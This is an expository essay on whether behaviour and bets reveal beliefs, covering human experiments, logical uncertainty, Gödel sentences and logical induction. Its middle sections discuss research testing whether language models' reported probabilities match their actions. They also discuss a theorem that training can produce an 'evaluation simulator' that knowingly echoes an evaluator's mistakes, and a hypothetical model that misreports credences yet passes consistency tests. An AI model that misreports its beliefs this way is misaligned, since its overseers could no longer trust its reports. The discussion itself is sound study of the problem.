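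Rey-Biel (2009) reported an overall rate of 67% in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*. He suggested three reasons why this was higher than Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's rate. His payoffs were single-digit sums in pounds, which made a best reply easier to calculate. He asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. And in each of his games the two players' winnings added up to £12, so neither could increase the total by giving up money. Since he changed all three things, we can't tell from his experiment how much each one mattered.

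There is separate evidence that the last reason matters. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or to pass, which usually makes the pot grow. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, found that people maximised their winnings, given their reported beliefs, more often when the total was fixed than when both players could gain from passing. Someone who passes even though she expects her opponent to take the larger share next may want the pair to have more money. That wish changes what a choice is worth to her without changing what she believes, as did the satisfaction that Heath and Tversky's students seemed to get from being right about a subject they knew. The experimenter records a mismatch between her choice and her reported belief only because he assumed that she wanted as much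 money as possible for herself.

### Beliefs that change when consulted

Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list earlier experiments with consistency rates from 52% to 89%, and propose that people often have no single belief to act on. Nora would be an example if her price for the ticket on rain depended on which fact the observer mentioned first. Wolff and Folli suggest that each time such people consult their belief, they draw one probability at random from a range and treat it as the right one.

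Suppose a player has to guess which of two boxes her opponent will choose. Each time she considers the question, she independently forms a credence in the left box, which is 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.7 with probability 2/3. She does this once to make her move and again when the experimenter asks what she believes. The two credences favour the same box with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)², or about 56%, so she will seem to contradict herself about 44% of the time. If her credence were instead 0.55 or 0.65 equally often, its average would still be 0.6, but she would never seem to contradict herself because both values favour the left box.

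Wolff and Folli arrived at this idea after an experiment surprised them. They had 55 people choose one of four boxes in each of 24 rounds. A player could win €7 by choosing a different box from someone who had played earlier, so the best reply was the box she thought that person was least likely to have chosen. Before each choice, the players saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. Wolff and Folli expected more information to make people more consistent, but the rate of consistency stayed at about 68% however many earlier choices the players saw.

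Wolff and Folli explain this with a model in which two effects cancel out. Information that agrees with what a player already thinks narrows her range of probabilities, while information that conflicts with it usually widens the range. They found both effects when they separated the two cases, but this is weak support for the model because they had built it to explain these data.

The next experiment was a better test. After people reported their beliefs, Wolff and Folli waited seven seconds and asked again, without showing them anything new. People often gave a different answer, and the model predicted when they would. This is hard to explain if people had a settled belief and merely made mistakes in acting on it. A third experiment also asked people how certain they were of their reported beliefs, and again linked uncertainty to inconsistent choices.

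If Wolff and Folli are right, a player's reports and actions sometimes differ even when she is honest and careful and has no unusual desire. She has a stable range of probabilities, and an observer could estimate its average by asking her many times. But she may not act on that average at any particular moment, and the observer can't learn it from a single report or move.

### Does asking change the action?

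Asking people to predict an opponent's move may make them think harder about their own, so asking could partly create the connection between belief and action that the experimenter then finds. Wolff and Folli list the rate of best replies in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment as 52% overall but 59% when people reported their beliefs first. However, in an earlier version of their paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004) reported that asking people for their beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on their later moves.

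Nyarko and Schotter checked whether reporting beliefs changed how students played by having 26 other students play without reporting any. 59% of their moves were best replies to the opponent's past average, compared with 55% among the students who had reported beliefs. Nyarko and Schotter considered this difference too small to matter.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking players for their beliefs changed how they played a repeated version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they don't. The change appeared only in the role where the possible winnings were very unequal. Asking also made the play fit models of belief better, so an observer who asks may become too confident in such models.

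Asking after the move avoids this problem but gives people a chance to justify what they have just done. An experimenter testing a person has to accept one risk or the other, because the person will remember whichever task came first.

### Testing language models without knowing what they want

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to written prompts. An experimenter can ask it for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, with neither conversation visible to the model during the other. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this separation to test whether the probabilities a model reports could be the beliefs behind its decisions.

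The experimenters assumed that human players wanted money. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. According to Yamin and colleagues, Pal and others tested in 2025 whether language models bet in the direction of their beliefs, but without a formal account of how closely bets and beliefs should correspond. A model should bet on an event at even odds whether it reports a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, so checking direction alone can't show whether the strength of the reported belief affects how the model bets.

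Yamin and colleagues' two tests require no assumptions about how much the model values each outcome, only a set of cases in which the experimenter knows the truth and the model doesn't. Suppose the cases are patients who may have a certain illness.

The first test is whether the model's actions carry any information about who is ill beyond what its reports contain. Suppose the model reports a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses the illness in 40 of the 100. If 30% was its real credence for every patient, none of its beliefs could have helped it pick out the ill ones, so about 12 of the 40 should be ill and about 18 of the other 60. If 20 of the 40 are ill and only 10 of the other 60, the model was using information that it left out of its reports.

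The model's utilities don't affect this prediction. Depending on how cautious she is, a doctor may diagnose few or many of the patients she gives a 30% chance of being ill, but she can't tell which of them are ill if she believes the same about all of them. The same is true of an agent that chooses partly at random.

A model that reports random numbers and acts at random would pass the first test, because its actions carry no information. The second test is therefore whether a model's actions shift in the right order as its reported probability rises. If the model can diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision, each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. Ruling out might get 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1.

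| Reported probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.40 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.75 |

The average should rise with the reported probability, and here it does. The experimenter doesn't know the right numbers for the model, so a computer tries all of them. The model passes if any set of numbers makes the average rise at every step where its behaviour changes. A model would fail if, for example, it diagnosed half of the patients in the middle group but only a tenth in each of the others, and deferred equally often in every group, because no numbers could make the average rise at both steps.

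Yamin and colleagues' Proposition 5 shows that a model passes both tests if and only if exactly the same data could have come from an agent that really holds the reported beliefs and chooses in a nearly rational way. Many kinds of agent count as nearly rational, including those that follow the softmax rule, which chooses better options more often but not always. An experimenter who has only the reports, the actions and the true outcomes, and who makes no assumptions about utilities, therefore can't learn more from any further test of this kind.

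One remaining assumption is that the value of an action can depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on other details of the case. Suppose a model believes that age makes no difference to an illness, but avoids diagnosing old people because the treatment is hard on them. If old people are in fact ill more often, its actions will carry information about who is ill, and it will fail the first test despite its honest reports. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation. If utilities could depend on every detail of a case, one could explain any behaviour by saying that the model likes to do what it does, as in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations.

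### What the models did

The experiment had four diagnosis tasks. Two used real patient records, one for possible structural heart disease and the other for possible diabetes. The other two used statistical models that a pediatric specialist had built for babies with a fever and babies who wouldn't stop crying. Yamin and colleagues took 200 cases from each task and ran each case five times. They tested GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, giving 16 combinations of model and task.

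All 16 failed the first test. To measure how much information the reports left out, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the true diagnosis from the reported probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the model's action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error.

| Model | Average reduction | Range over the four tasks | Clear passes on the second test |
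|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.9% to 9.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −0.1% to 18.4% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −3.5% to 22.4% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 5.0% to about 30% | 2 of 4 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the gaps are small for the strongest models. This is fair on average, but the gaps vary widely between tasks. On heart disease, DeepSeek's actions reduced the error by 22%, so its reported probabilities left out much of what it was acting on.

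On the second test, 9 of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Six were borderline, including all four models on the diabetes task, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. Llama also had the widest margin of all on the crying task, but its actions there still carried information that its reports left out. A model's reports can therefore track its actions without fully capturing what it is acting on.

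A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. Suppose it has a credence of 0.2 for one group of patients and 0.4 for another, but rounds both to 0.3 when asked. If it diagnoses more of the second group, its actions will reveal a difference that its reports don't. Random variation in the reports would have the same effect, as it would for Wolff and Folli's players, who drew one probability for the report and another for the move.

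Yamin and colleagues also measured how steady the reports were. They asked for the same probabilities again, but told the model that its answer would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the new wording changed the answers about as much as repeating the original question did. For Llama, it changed them much more.

The reported probabilities should also agree with each other. If 40% of patients smoke, and the illness affects 30% of smokers and 10% of everyone else, then the overall probability of illness must be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 18%. The models often broke this rule by a wide margin. Those that did well on the tests of action didn't necessarily give consistent reports, so an agent can act on its reported beliefs even when they contradict each other.

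### What passing would prove

A model that passed both tests could still be misreporting its beliefs. Suppose it considers a missed illness and a false alarm equally bad, so it diagnoses whenever its credence is above 0.5, but it always reports half of its credence. It therefore diagnoses whenever its report is above 0.25. The halved reports sort the patients exactly as its credences do, so it passes both tests. An observer who trusted the reports would conclude that it considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm, because that would make 0.25 the right threshold for diagnosis.

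The difficulty with Mr Smith and Mr Jones arises here too, because a change in utilities can offset a change in beliefs. Yamin and colleagues say that passing the test is closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it, and that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately deceive and still pass.

### Can training guarantee honest reports?

Developers could try to train an agent to be honest by rewarding correct answers, instead of testing its reports afterwards. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that this can't guarantee honesty, even if every reward during training is correct. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most likely, and truthful if it is true. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call can be honest without being truthful.

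An agent might learn to say whether computer code is correct by having an engineer check its answers. If she makes no mistakes on the 1,000 programs used in training, an honest agent gets full marks, and so does an agent that predicts what she will say. Both agents then see a program with a bug too subtle for her to find. The honest agent says the program is faulty. The other agent also believes it is faulty, but says it is correct because the engineer would. Friedl and colleagues call this second agent an evaluation simulator.

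The proof follows the example. During training, the goals of telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator reward exactly the same answers, so feedback on answers can't separate them. They come apart only where the evaluator is wrong. The theorem has several conditions:

- The evaluator rewards whatever she thinks is the right answer. She makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations.
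- The training method is indifferent between agents that do perfectly in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.
- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and the agent isn't mistaken about what it directly observes.
- Each question is about the value of one variable, and the agent answers with its single best guess instead of a credence.

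The second condition makes the theorem narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem wouldn't cover a method that favoured honest agents over evaluation simulators, perhaps because honesty was simpler to learn. But the developers would need some reason to think their method did this, and the agent's answers in training couldn't provide one. The theorem also shows only that training may produce a dishonest agent, not how likely that is.

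The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always approves programs with a certain kind of bug. An honest agent loses marks on these programs, so any agent that gets the highest possible score must repeat her mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, every such agent is dishonest.

This is consistent with the success of scoring rules with people. Nyarko and Schotter could pay for honest forecasts because their players already wanted money and learned the true outcome after every round. Training by feedback, however, shapes what the agent wants, and developers need its answers to stay honest after the rewards stop.

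Yamin and colleagues' first test has a similar limit, because the experimenter must know the true outcome of each case. An evaluation simulator could pass on every case people can check and still report other people's beliefs instead of its own on the rest. Its answer about the subtle bug wouldn't show what it believed.

The theorem doesn't apply to methods that look inside the agent. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. But many probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. Yamin and colleagues point out that these labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief.

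## Can behaviour reveal beliefs about mathematics, including Gödel's sentence?

The engineer who missed a subtle bug had the whole program in front of her. She needed more time to think, not more evidence about the world. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish this kind of uncertainty from the ordinary kind, which comes from missing evidence. Someone who knows which program a computer is running may be unsure of its output because she hasn't seen the input, and then she has to look. Or she may have seen the input but not had time to work out what the program does with it.

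Bets can measure both kinds. Bloom and Demski ask in *Logical Uncertainty* whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). Nobody has computed this digit, and the intuitive answer is a probability of 0.5. If Nora agrees, she will pay up to 50p for a unit bet that the digit is odd, and she won't mind whether a £100 prize depends on the digit being odd or on a coin landing heads. Her revealed credence is 1/2 by any of the four classic methods.

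### Why Savage's theorem has no room for this credence

The digits of pi, unlike the weather, are the same in all of Savage's states of the world. Suppose the googolth digit is odd. A ticket that pays £100 if that digit is odd then pays £100 in every state, so in Savage's theory it is the same act as a gift of £100.

Nora values the ticket exactly as much as £100 on heads, but she would much rather have a gift of £100 than either. If the ticket and the gift are the same act, her preferences contradict each other and no probability function describes them. To fit the theory, her credence that the digit is odd would have to be 1. If the digit is even, the ticket is the same act as getting nothing, and that credence would have to be 0.

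The rules of probability give the same result. If one statement implies another, an agent's credence in the second must be at least as high as in the first. In standard logic, every statement implies a mathematical truth. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of a true claim about a distant digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The rules thus require what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means believing every logical consequence of what one believes, including all logical truths.

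Savage knew about the problem. He wrote that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the problem from that passage.

Nora can also lose money for certain. If the digit is even, a bookmaker who knows this can sell her the ticket for 50p at no risk to himself. This takes only one bet, so we can't attribute the loss to the package principle, as we could with Dutch books made of several bets. But she hasn't reasoned badly, and her price accurately measures her credence, even though the theorem meant to justify that measurement doesn't cover her.

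### Beliefs in plans and beliefs in sentences

In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) keeps the idea that choices reveal beliefs but gives up on assigning them exact numbers. He points out that people make incoherent choices all the time, even though such choices are unwise.

In one of Parikh's two senses of belief, an agent with a plan believes a sentence if it is true in every relevant situation where the plan would work. A dog digging for a bone believes that there is a bone under it, because digging succeeds only where there is one. But a mathematical truth holds in every situation, so by this definition the dog also believes every theorem of arithmetic. Parikh himself remarks that it is odd for creatures without language to be logically omniscient.

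Parikh's other kind of belief applies only to agents with language. They have a stock of sentences, and their plans include tests such as "if this sentence is true, do one thing; otherwise, do another". An agent that reaches such a test and does the first thing believes the sentence. Parikh's example is Lois Lane, who plans that when she sees Clark Kent, she will ask him whether he is coming to dinner. She sees Superman on her balcony and doesn't ask because, although Superman is Clark Kent, "I am seeing Clark Kent" isn't in her stock of sentences.

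Behaviour can reveal mathematical beliefs in the same way. Suppose a caretaker has to send 4,731 chairs to three halls. He plans to send equal loads if the number is divisible by three, and otherwise to keep a van back for the extra chairs. If he keeps a van back, he doesn't believe that 4,731 is divisible by three, although it is and he knows enough arithmetic to work it out. This inference is correct, but the observer has to know his plan to make it, because he might have kept the van back in case a chair broke.

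### One agent with several sets of credences

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) want to keep credences and expected utility while allowing for ordinary ignorance of logic. In their example, Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left a note with the answer, and reading it takes a tiny effort. Watson should obviously read the note, but standard theory gives him a credence of 1 in the right answer from the start, which implies that reading it would be a waste of effort.

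Watson is in the same position as Ramsey's traveller, who could walk across a field to ask the way. If Watson would lose 1,000,000 from the explosion and 1 from reading the note, he should read it unless his credence in his best guess is above 0.999999. If he reads it, an observer can infer that he is not that sure.

If Watson's credences could break the rules of probability freely, he could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, and nobody who understands the word "and" should be. Elga and Rayo show that if he has only one set of credences, they can't respect easy implications without also respecting hard ones. A proof is a chain of easy steps, so if his credence never falls from one step to the next, it can't be lower at the end than at the beginning. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in the axioms would need at least 0.99 in even the most surprising theorem that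 follows from them.

Their solution is to give the agent several sets of credences, each for use in different conditions. Suppose two people are trying to complete an English word with four blanks followed by MT. Both can spell "dreamt", and both would say yes if someone asked whether it ends in MT, but only one of them thinks of the word. The other has access to this information when answering the question, but not when filling in the blanks. Each set of credences obeys the rules of probability, and the agent maximises expected utility with whichever set belongs to the condition she is in. She must respect an easy implication only when she has the relevant sentences in mind.

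Moriarty also offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first, Watson thinks this might well be true. If his credence is above 0.05, he should take the bet. But suppose he then works through the sentence. The part before the first main "and" is true exactly when it is sunny, and the last part is true exactly when it is windy. The part between them rules out weather that is both sunny and windy. The whole sentence is therefore a contradiction, so his credence falls to 0 and he declines the bet.

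An observer who offered Watson the bet and demanded an instant answer would infer a credence above 0.05, while one who gave him a minute would infer a credence below 0.05. Neither would be mistaken, because Watson's credence depends on what he has in mind. Elga and Rayo treat belief as a feature of the whole collection of credences, so an observer can't infer it from a choice made in one condition. For example, the puzzler who leaves the squares blank believes that "dreamt" is a word, but an observer couldn't infer this from the blank squares.

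Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, finds models with separate sets of credences more promising than their main rival but still too crude. The rival lets agents give some credence to impossible situations, such as one in which the rules of arithmetic hold but the googolth digit of pi differs from what they determine. Schwarz asks what the impossible situation would be when he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knows how the bishop moves and what he could do in reply, so he doesn't believe any particular falsehood. He has all the information but fails to put it together. However, a typical person can put together two or three facts and act on the result, and fails only with seven or eight. Schwarz knows of no model with separate sets of credences that accounts for this.

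### Finding out which implications an agent sees

An observer can also try to infer from the agent's bets which situations she considers possible, rather than assume them. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020) do this in *Failures of Contingent Thinking* with tickets that have more than one way to win.

Suppose an envelope contains a number, and Nora has a ticket that pays £100 if the number is divisible by three. The observer offers to make the ticket also pay if the number is divisible by nine. Every multiple of nine is a multiple of three, so the addition is worthless. If Nora would pay 50p for it, she hasn't seen this. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's definition, an agent perceives one statement as implying another if adding the first to a ticket that already pays on the second never makes the ticket more valuable to her, whatever else it pays on.

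They prove that these perceived implications fit a set of states under very weak conditions. The main condition is that if the agent likes bet A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. If there are finitely many different statements, the smallest such set is unique. The states are the agent's own, and some may be logically impossible. Nora would pay more for a ticket that wins whether the googolth digit is odd or even than for one that wins in only one of those cases, so her set includes a state for each, although one of them can't happen. Her credence of 1/2 can then be represented as a probability over these states.

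Piermont and Zuazo-Garin apply this to a voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. A hidden colour was red or blue with equal probability. Each person saw a clue that was right two thirds of the time, then voted along with two computers, and won $20 if the majority picked the hidden colour. If the colour was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with probability 2/3. A person's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the colour is blue, so she should vote blue whatever her clue. About 80% of people didn't follow this strategy, even after 40 rounds. People did much better when they saw the computers' votes before casting their own.

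These people had read the rules, so they had all the information they needed. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin interpret the votes to mean that the participants failed to see that "the computers disagree" implies "the colour is blue", but the experiment didn't include the bets that would test this directly.

The test has practical problems too. With ten statements, an observer checking one implication between two of them has to consider 256 combinations of the other eight as extra ways to win. Nora may also pay nothing for the addition because she is sure the number isn't a multiple of nine, without having thought about threes. The observer can rule this out by checking that she would pay something for a ticket on nine alone. It is harder to avoid prompting her, because a ticket that mentions both three and nine draws her attention to both. On Elga and Rayo's account, that can be enough for her to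 see a connection she would otherwise have missed.

### How Gödel's sentence works

Someone with enough time could compute the googolth digit of pi and settle Nora's bet. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to build sentences of arithmetic that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

A formal theory T is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, where a computer can check every proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

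Computers store every text as a number, and we can likewise number every formula and every proof in T. "Proof number n proves sentence number m" then becomes a claim about two whole numbers, and we can check it by calculation within T. "T proves sentence number m" becomes the claim that there is such an n.

We now need a sentence of arithmetic about its own number. The diagonal lemma provides one. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express through their numbers, there is a sentence that T proves to be true exactly when that sentence itself has the property. The construction goes as follows, with invented numbers that are far smaller than real ones:

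1. Take a formula with a gap in it, such as "x is even", and fill the gap with the formula's own number. If "x is even" is formula 52, the result is "52 is even". Call this self-filling. It is a calculation on numbers, so arithmetic can describe it.
2. Choose a property F and write the formula "the result of self-filling formula x has property F". This formula has a number too, say 900.
3. Self-fill it. The result is "the result of self-filling formula 900 has property F".
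4. The result of self-filling formula 900 is the sentence we have just written. It is therefore true exactly when it has property F itself.

If F is the property of having no proof in T, the lemma gives the Gödel sentence G, which is true exactly when T does not prove G.

If T proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because the proof could be checked in T. But T also proves that G is true exactly when G has no proof, so T would contradict itself. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true. If everything T proves is true, T doesn't prove the negation of G either.

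G is about whole numbers and, through the numbering, about proofs in T. It isn't about Nora, so her beliefs and bets can't affect whether it's true. She also has a good reason to believe G, because it follows if T is consistent. If her credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent is 0.99, her credence in its Gödel sentence should be at least 0.99. No proof in T could make her this confident in G, since T can't prove its own consistency.

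### A bet that never pays

Suppose Nora is certain that T is consistent, and therefore certain of G. An observer offers her a unit bet on G. The natural way to settle a bet in mathematics is to wait for a proof, so the ticket will pay £1 when someone proves G in T.

If T is consistent, that day never comes. Nora knows this, so she won't pay anything for the ticket. The bet can't reveal her stable belief in G, because De Finetti's method gives her a revealed credence of 0 in a sentence she is certain of. She won't pay for a ticket on the negation of G either, so her two revealed credences add up to 0 instead of 1.

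If she has slight doubts about G, her price for the ticket moves the wrong way, rising as her credence in G falls. The ticket is a bet on whether T proves G, and T proves G exactly when G is false. So with a credence of 0.99 in G, she has a credence of 0.01 that the ticket will pay, and she would give 1p for it. With a credence of 0.9, she would give 10p.

We learn even less from the price when the sentence doesn't concern T's proofs. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A mathematician who knows this and trusts the axioms would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out only once the hypothesis is proved from them, whether her credence in it is 0.1 or 0.9. She may also have no credence to reveal, because some mathematicians doubt that the hypothesis is either true or false.

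The observer could use a stronger theory to decide which tickets pay. Let T₂ be T with the added axiom that T is consistent. T₂ proves G, so the ticket pays £1 and Nora will pay up to £1 for it, which matches her belief. But the diagonal lemma gives T₂ its own Gödel sentence, G₂. If T₂ is consistent, it can't prove G₂, so a ticket on G₂ will never pay under its rules. A third theory can settle G₂, but it leaves G₃ open, and so on. No consistent theory whose proofs a computer can check will settle every sentence of arithmetic.

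Nora also has to accept the judge. A sceptic who doubts that T is consistent will also pay £1 for the ticket on G if he knows that T₂ proves G. His price reflects what he expects the judge to decide, even though his credence in G may be only 0.3.

### A market for unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction prices all such sentences without waiting for a proof of each. *Logical Induction* describes a market that sells shares in every sentence of a formal language, where each share is a bet that pays $1 if it wins. The prices represent an idealised reasoner's beliefs and change from day to day as a slow process proves more theorems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents the theory as one answer to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it hasn't proved or disproved.

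The prices must meet the logical induction criterion. Roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy may earn unlimited profits from the market while risking only a limited amount. "Efficiently" means in polynomial time, so the computing time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task. The criterion relaxes the ban on Dutch books, because prices can meet it even if a bookmaker who spends a billion years computing a digit of pi can take money from the market.

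Distant digits of pi show how the criterion works. Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. About one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who knows nothing else can sell a share on each digit, keeping 30 cents nine times out of ten and losing 70 cents the other time. Her average profit per share is

0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 70 = 20 cents

and it adds up without limit. To stop this, the prices must settle at around 10 cents, where her average profit is zero. If no efficient method predicts the digits any better, nobody can beat that price. Nora's 50p for an odd digit is reasonable for the same reason.

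The market needs another way to value shares in sentences that no proof will settle. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) explains the method, which uses every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems proved so far true. A trader's shares have a value under each labelling. One share in G and one in its negation are together worth exactly $1 under all of them, so a trader can value the pair at $1 even though neither share will ever pay.

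If both shares cost nothing, as they did for Nora, a trader could collect a pair every day and her holdings would grow by $1 a day. The criterion rules this out, so in the long run the two prices must add up to $1.

The price of G can't sink towards zero either. A trader could buy one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. She would never spend more than $1, but she would own more and more shares, each worth $1 if G is true. T never refutes G, so some labelling always makes G true, and the criterion counts her gains on that labelling as unlimited. Buying shares in the negation of G in the same way keeps the price of G from rising towards $1.

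The price of G therefore settles strictly between $0 and $1, though the criterion doesn't determine where. G amounts to the claim that no number is the number of a proof of G in T. However many numbers the market checks, the price of G won't converge to $1, so the market, unlike Nora, never becomes certain of G.

These are the prices that an ideal reasoner would set, and an observer would have trouble getting similar prices from Nora. In the model, a share in G is valuable because there is a labelling on which G is true, but that value isn't money Nora can spend. A bookmaker could promise to pay £1 for a share in G together with a share in its negation. The pair would then be worth £1 to her, but the promise doesn't determine how to divide the £1 between the two shares. She would price G at whatever she expected other people to pay for it.

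Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that the market takes T's theorems as given, so it can't explain why anyone should trust T. They would like to be able to say that formal theories are worth trusting because traders who rely on them make money. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and that its good properties may take a very long time to appear.

### Turning the bet into a game

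G is easier to bet on if the ticket pays first. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that a bet on "Bob is immortal" can never pay out if the holder must wait until Bob is shown to be immortal, but it can pay £1 at once, on condition that the holder returns it if Bob dies. The same arrangement works for G, because a proof of G in T would show that G is false. The observer gives Nora £1 now, and she returns it if anyone ever finds such a proof. If her credence in G is 0.99, she is 99% confident that she will keep the £1, so she will pay 99p for the ticket.

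Many sentences are harder to settle. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and mathematicians suspect that there are infinitely many. Neither finding another pair nor failing to find one would show whether they are right. The observer could try checking such sentences against only the numbers up to some limit, and raising the limit each day, but the result can be wrong every time. "There is a largest number" is false, yet it is true of the numbers up to 10 and of the numbers up to a million, so a ticket settled this way would be worth £1 every day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, once sentences are complicated enough, no computable rule can value tickets so that the value always approaches £1 for true sentences and zero for false ones.

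They therefore turn the bet into a game between the ticket's holder, who tries to verify the sentence, and its seller, who tries to falsify it. The holder chooses the numbers for every "there is a number" in the sentence, and the seller chooses them for every "for all numbers". The players take turns in the order of the sentence until only a calculation is left, and the holder wins £1 if it comes out in her favour. If she bets on "there is a largest number", she has to name one, and the seller then beats her by adding 1. If she bets that there are infinitely many twin primes, she has to find a pair above any number the seller names.

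In this idealised market, computer programs trade these tickets and play the games. The price of every sentence settles in the long run. It approaches £1 if the holder has a computable strategy that beats every computable strategy for the seller, and zero if the seller has a computable strategy that beats every computable strategy for the holder. The result doesn't determine the price when neither side has such a strategy, and the prices need not behave like ordinary probabilities.

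The game recovers G completely. To win, the seller has to name a number that codes a proof of G in T. If T is consistent, no such number exists, so the holder wins without doing anything and the price approaches £1. The players need only check whether the seller's number codes a proof, so they don't need a theory to decide who won.

With real people, the price also depends on how skilled the players are. Suppose Nora's credence in G is 0.9, and she thinks that if G is false, the seller has only a 10% chance of finding the proof. Her chance of winning is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so she will pay 99p, and the observer will overestimate her credence. With twin primes, the observer will underestimate her credence instead. Suppose she is 95% sure that there are infinitely many pairs, but expects the seller to name a number with a googol digits. If she thinks she would have a 20% chance of finding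 a pair above it when there are infinitely many, the ticket is worth 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, or 19p, to her.

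## Can bets reveal what an agent believes about its own future actions?

Nora could not change the weather or the digits of pi. But people also bet on things they control, such as whether they will finish a marathon or give up smoking, and the bet gives them a new reason to do whatever would win it.

Ann can walk or drive to work tomorrow. Walking is worth 3 more to her than driving, each unit of money is worth 1 to her, and she is sure that she will walk. An observer offers her a ticket that pays 10 if she drives. If she buys the ticket she will drive, because the prize outweighs the 3 she loses by not walking. That leaves her 7 better off, so she will pay up to 7 for the ticket. De Finetti's method divides the price by the prize and gives her a revealed credence of 0.7 in driving. But she never had that credence, because before the offer she was sure that she would walk, and once she has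 the ticket she is sure that she will drive.

In general, let d be the cost to her of switching and S the prize, with S greater than d. The ticket is worth S − d to her, so

revealed credence = (S − d) / S = 1 − d/S

Ann's actual credence doesn't appear in the formula. For her, d is 3, and the result depends on the size of the prize the observer happens to choose.

| Prize | Most she will pay | Revealed credence in driving |
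|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 27 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 297 | 0.99 |

An observer who knows that Ann controls the result can work out from her price of 7 how much she prefers walking (10 − 7 = 3), but not how likely she thought she was to walk.

He could also notice that something is wrong by asking her to issue the ticket instead of buying it. She would pay 7 to buy it, but she will issue it for almost nothing because she means to walk anyway. By contrast, a cautious bettor would ask more to sell a ticket than they would pay to buy it. Nobody could cheat Ann by selling her a ticket for 7 and buying the same ticket from her for a penny. She wouldn't agree to both trades, because the two tickets together would give her no reason to drive.

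Small prizes remove the distortion. A prize of 2 isn't worth driving for, so the ticket doesn't change what Ann does and her price reflects her credence. This works even if she isn't sure what she will do. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance her knee will hurt tomorrow, in which case she will drive anyway. A ticket that pays 2 is then worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to her, which gives the correct credence of 0.1. A ticket that pays 10 is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, which wrongly gives 0.73.

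If a prize of 2 is too small for her to take seriously, the experimenter can make a hundred offers with larger prizes and play out only one, picked at random after she has travelled. A prize of 10 is worth only 0.1 to her when she decides how to travel, so she will walk unless her knee hurts.

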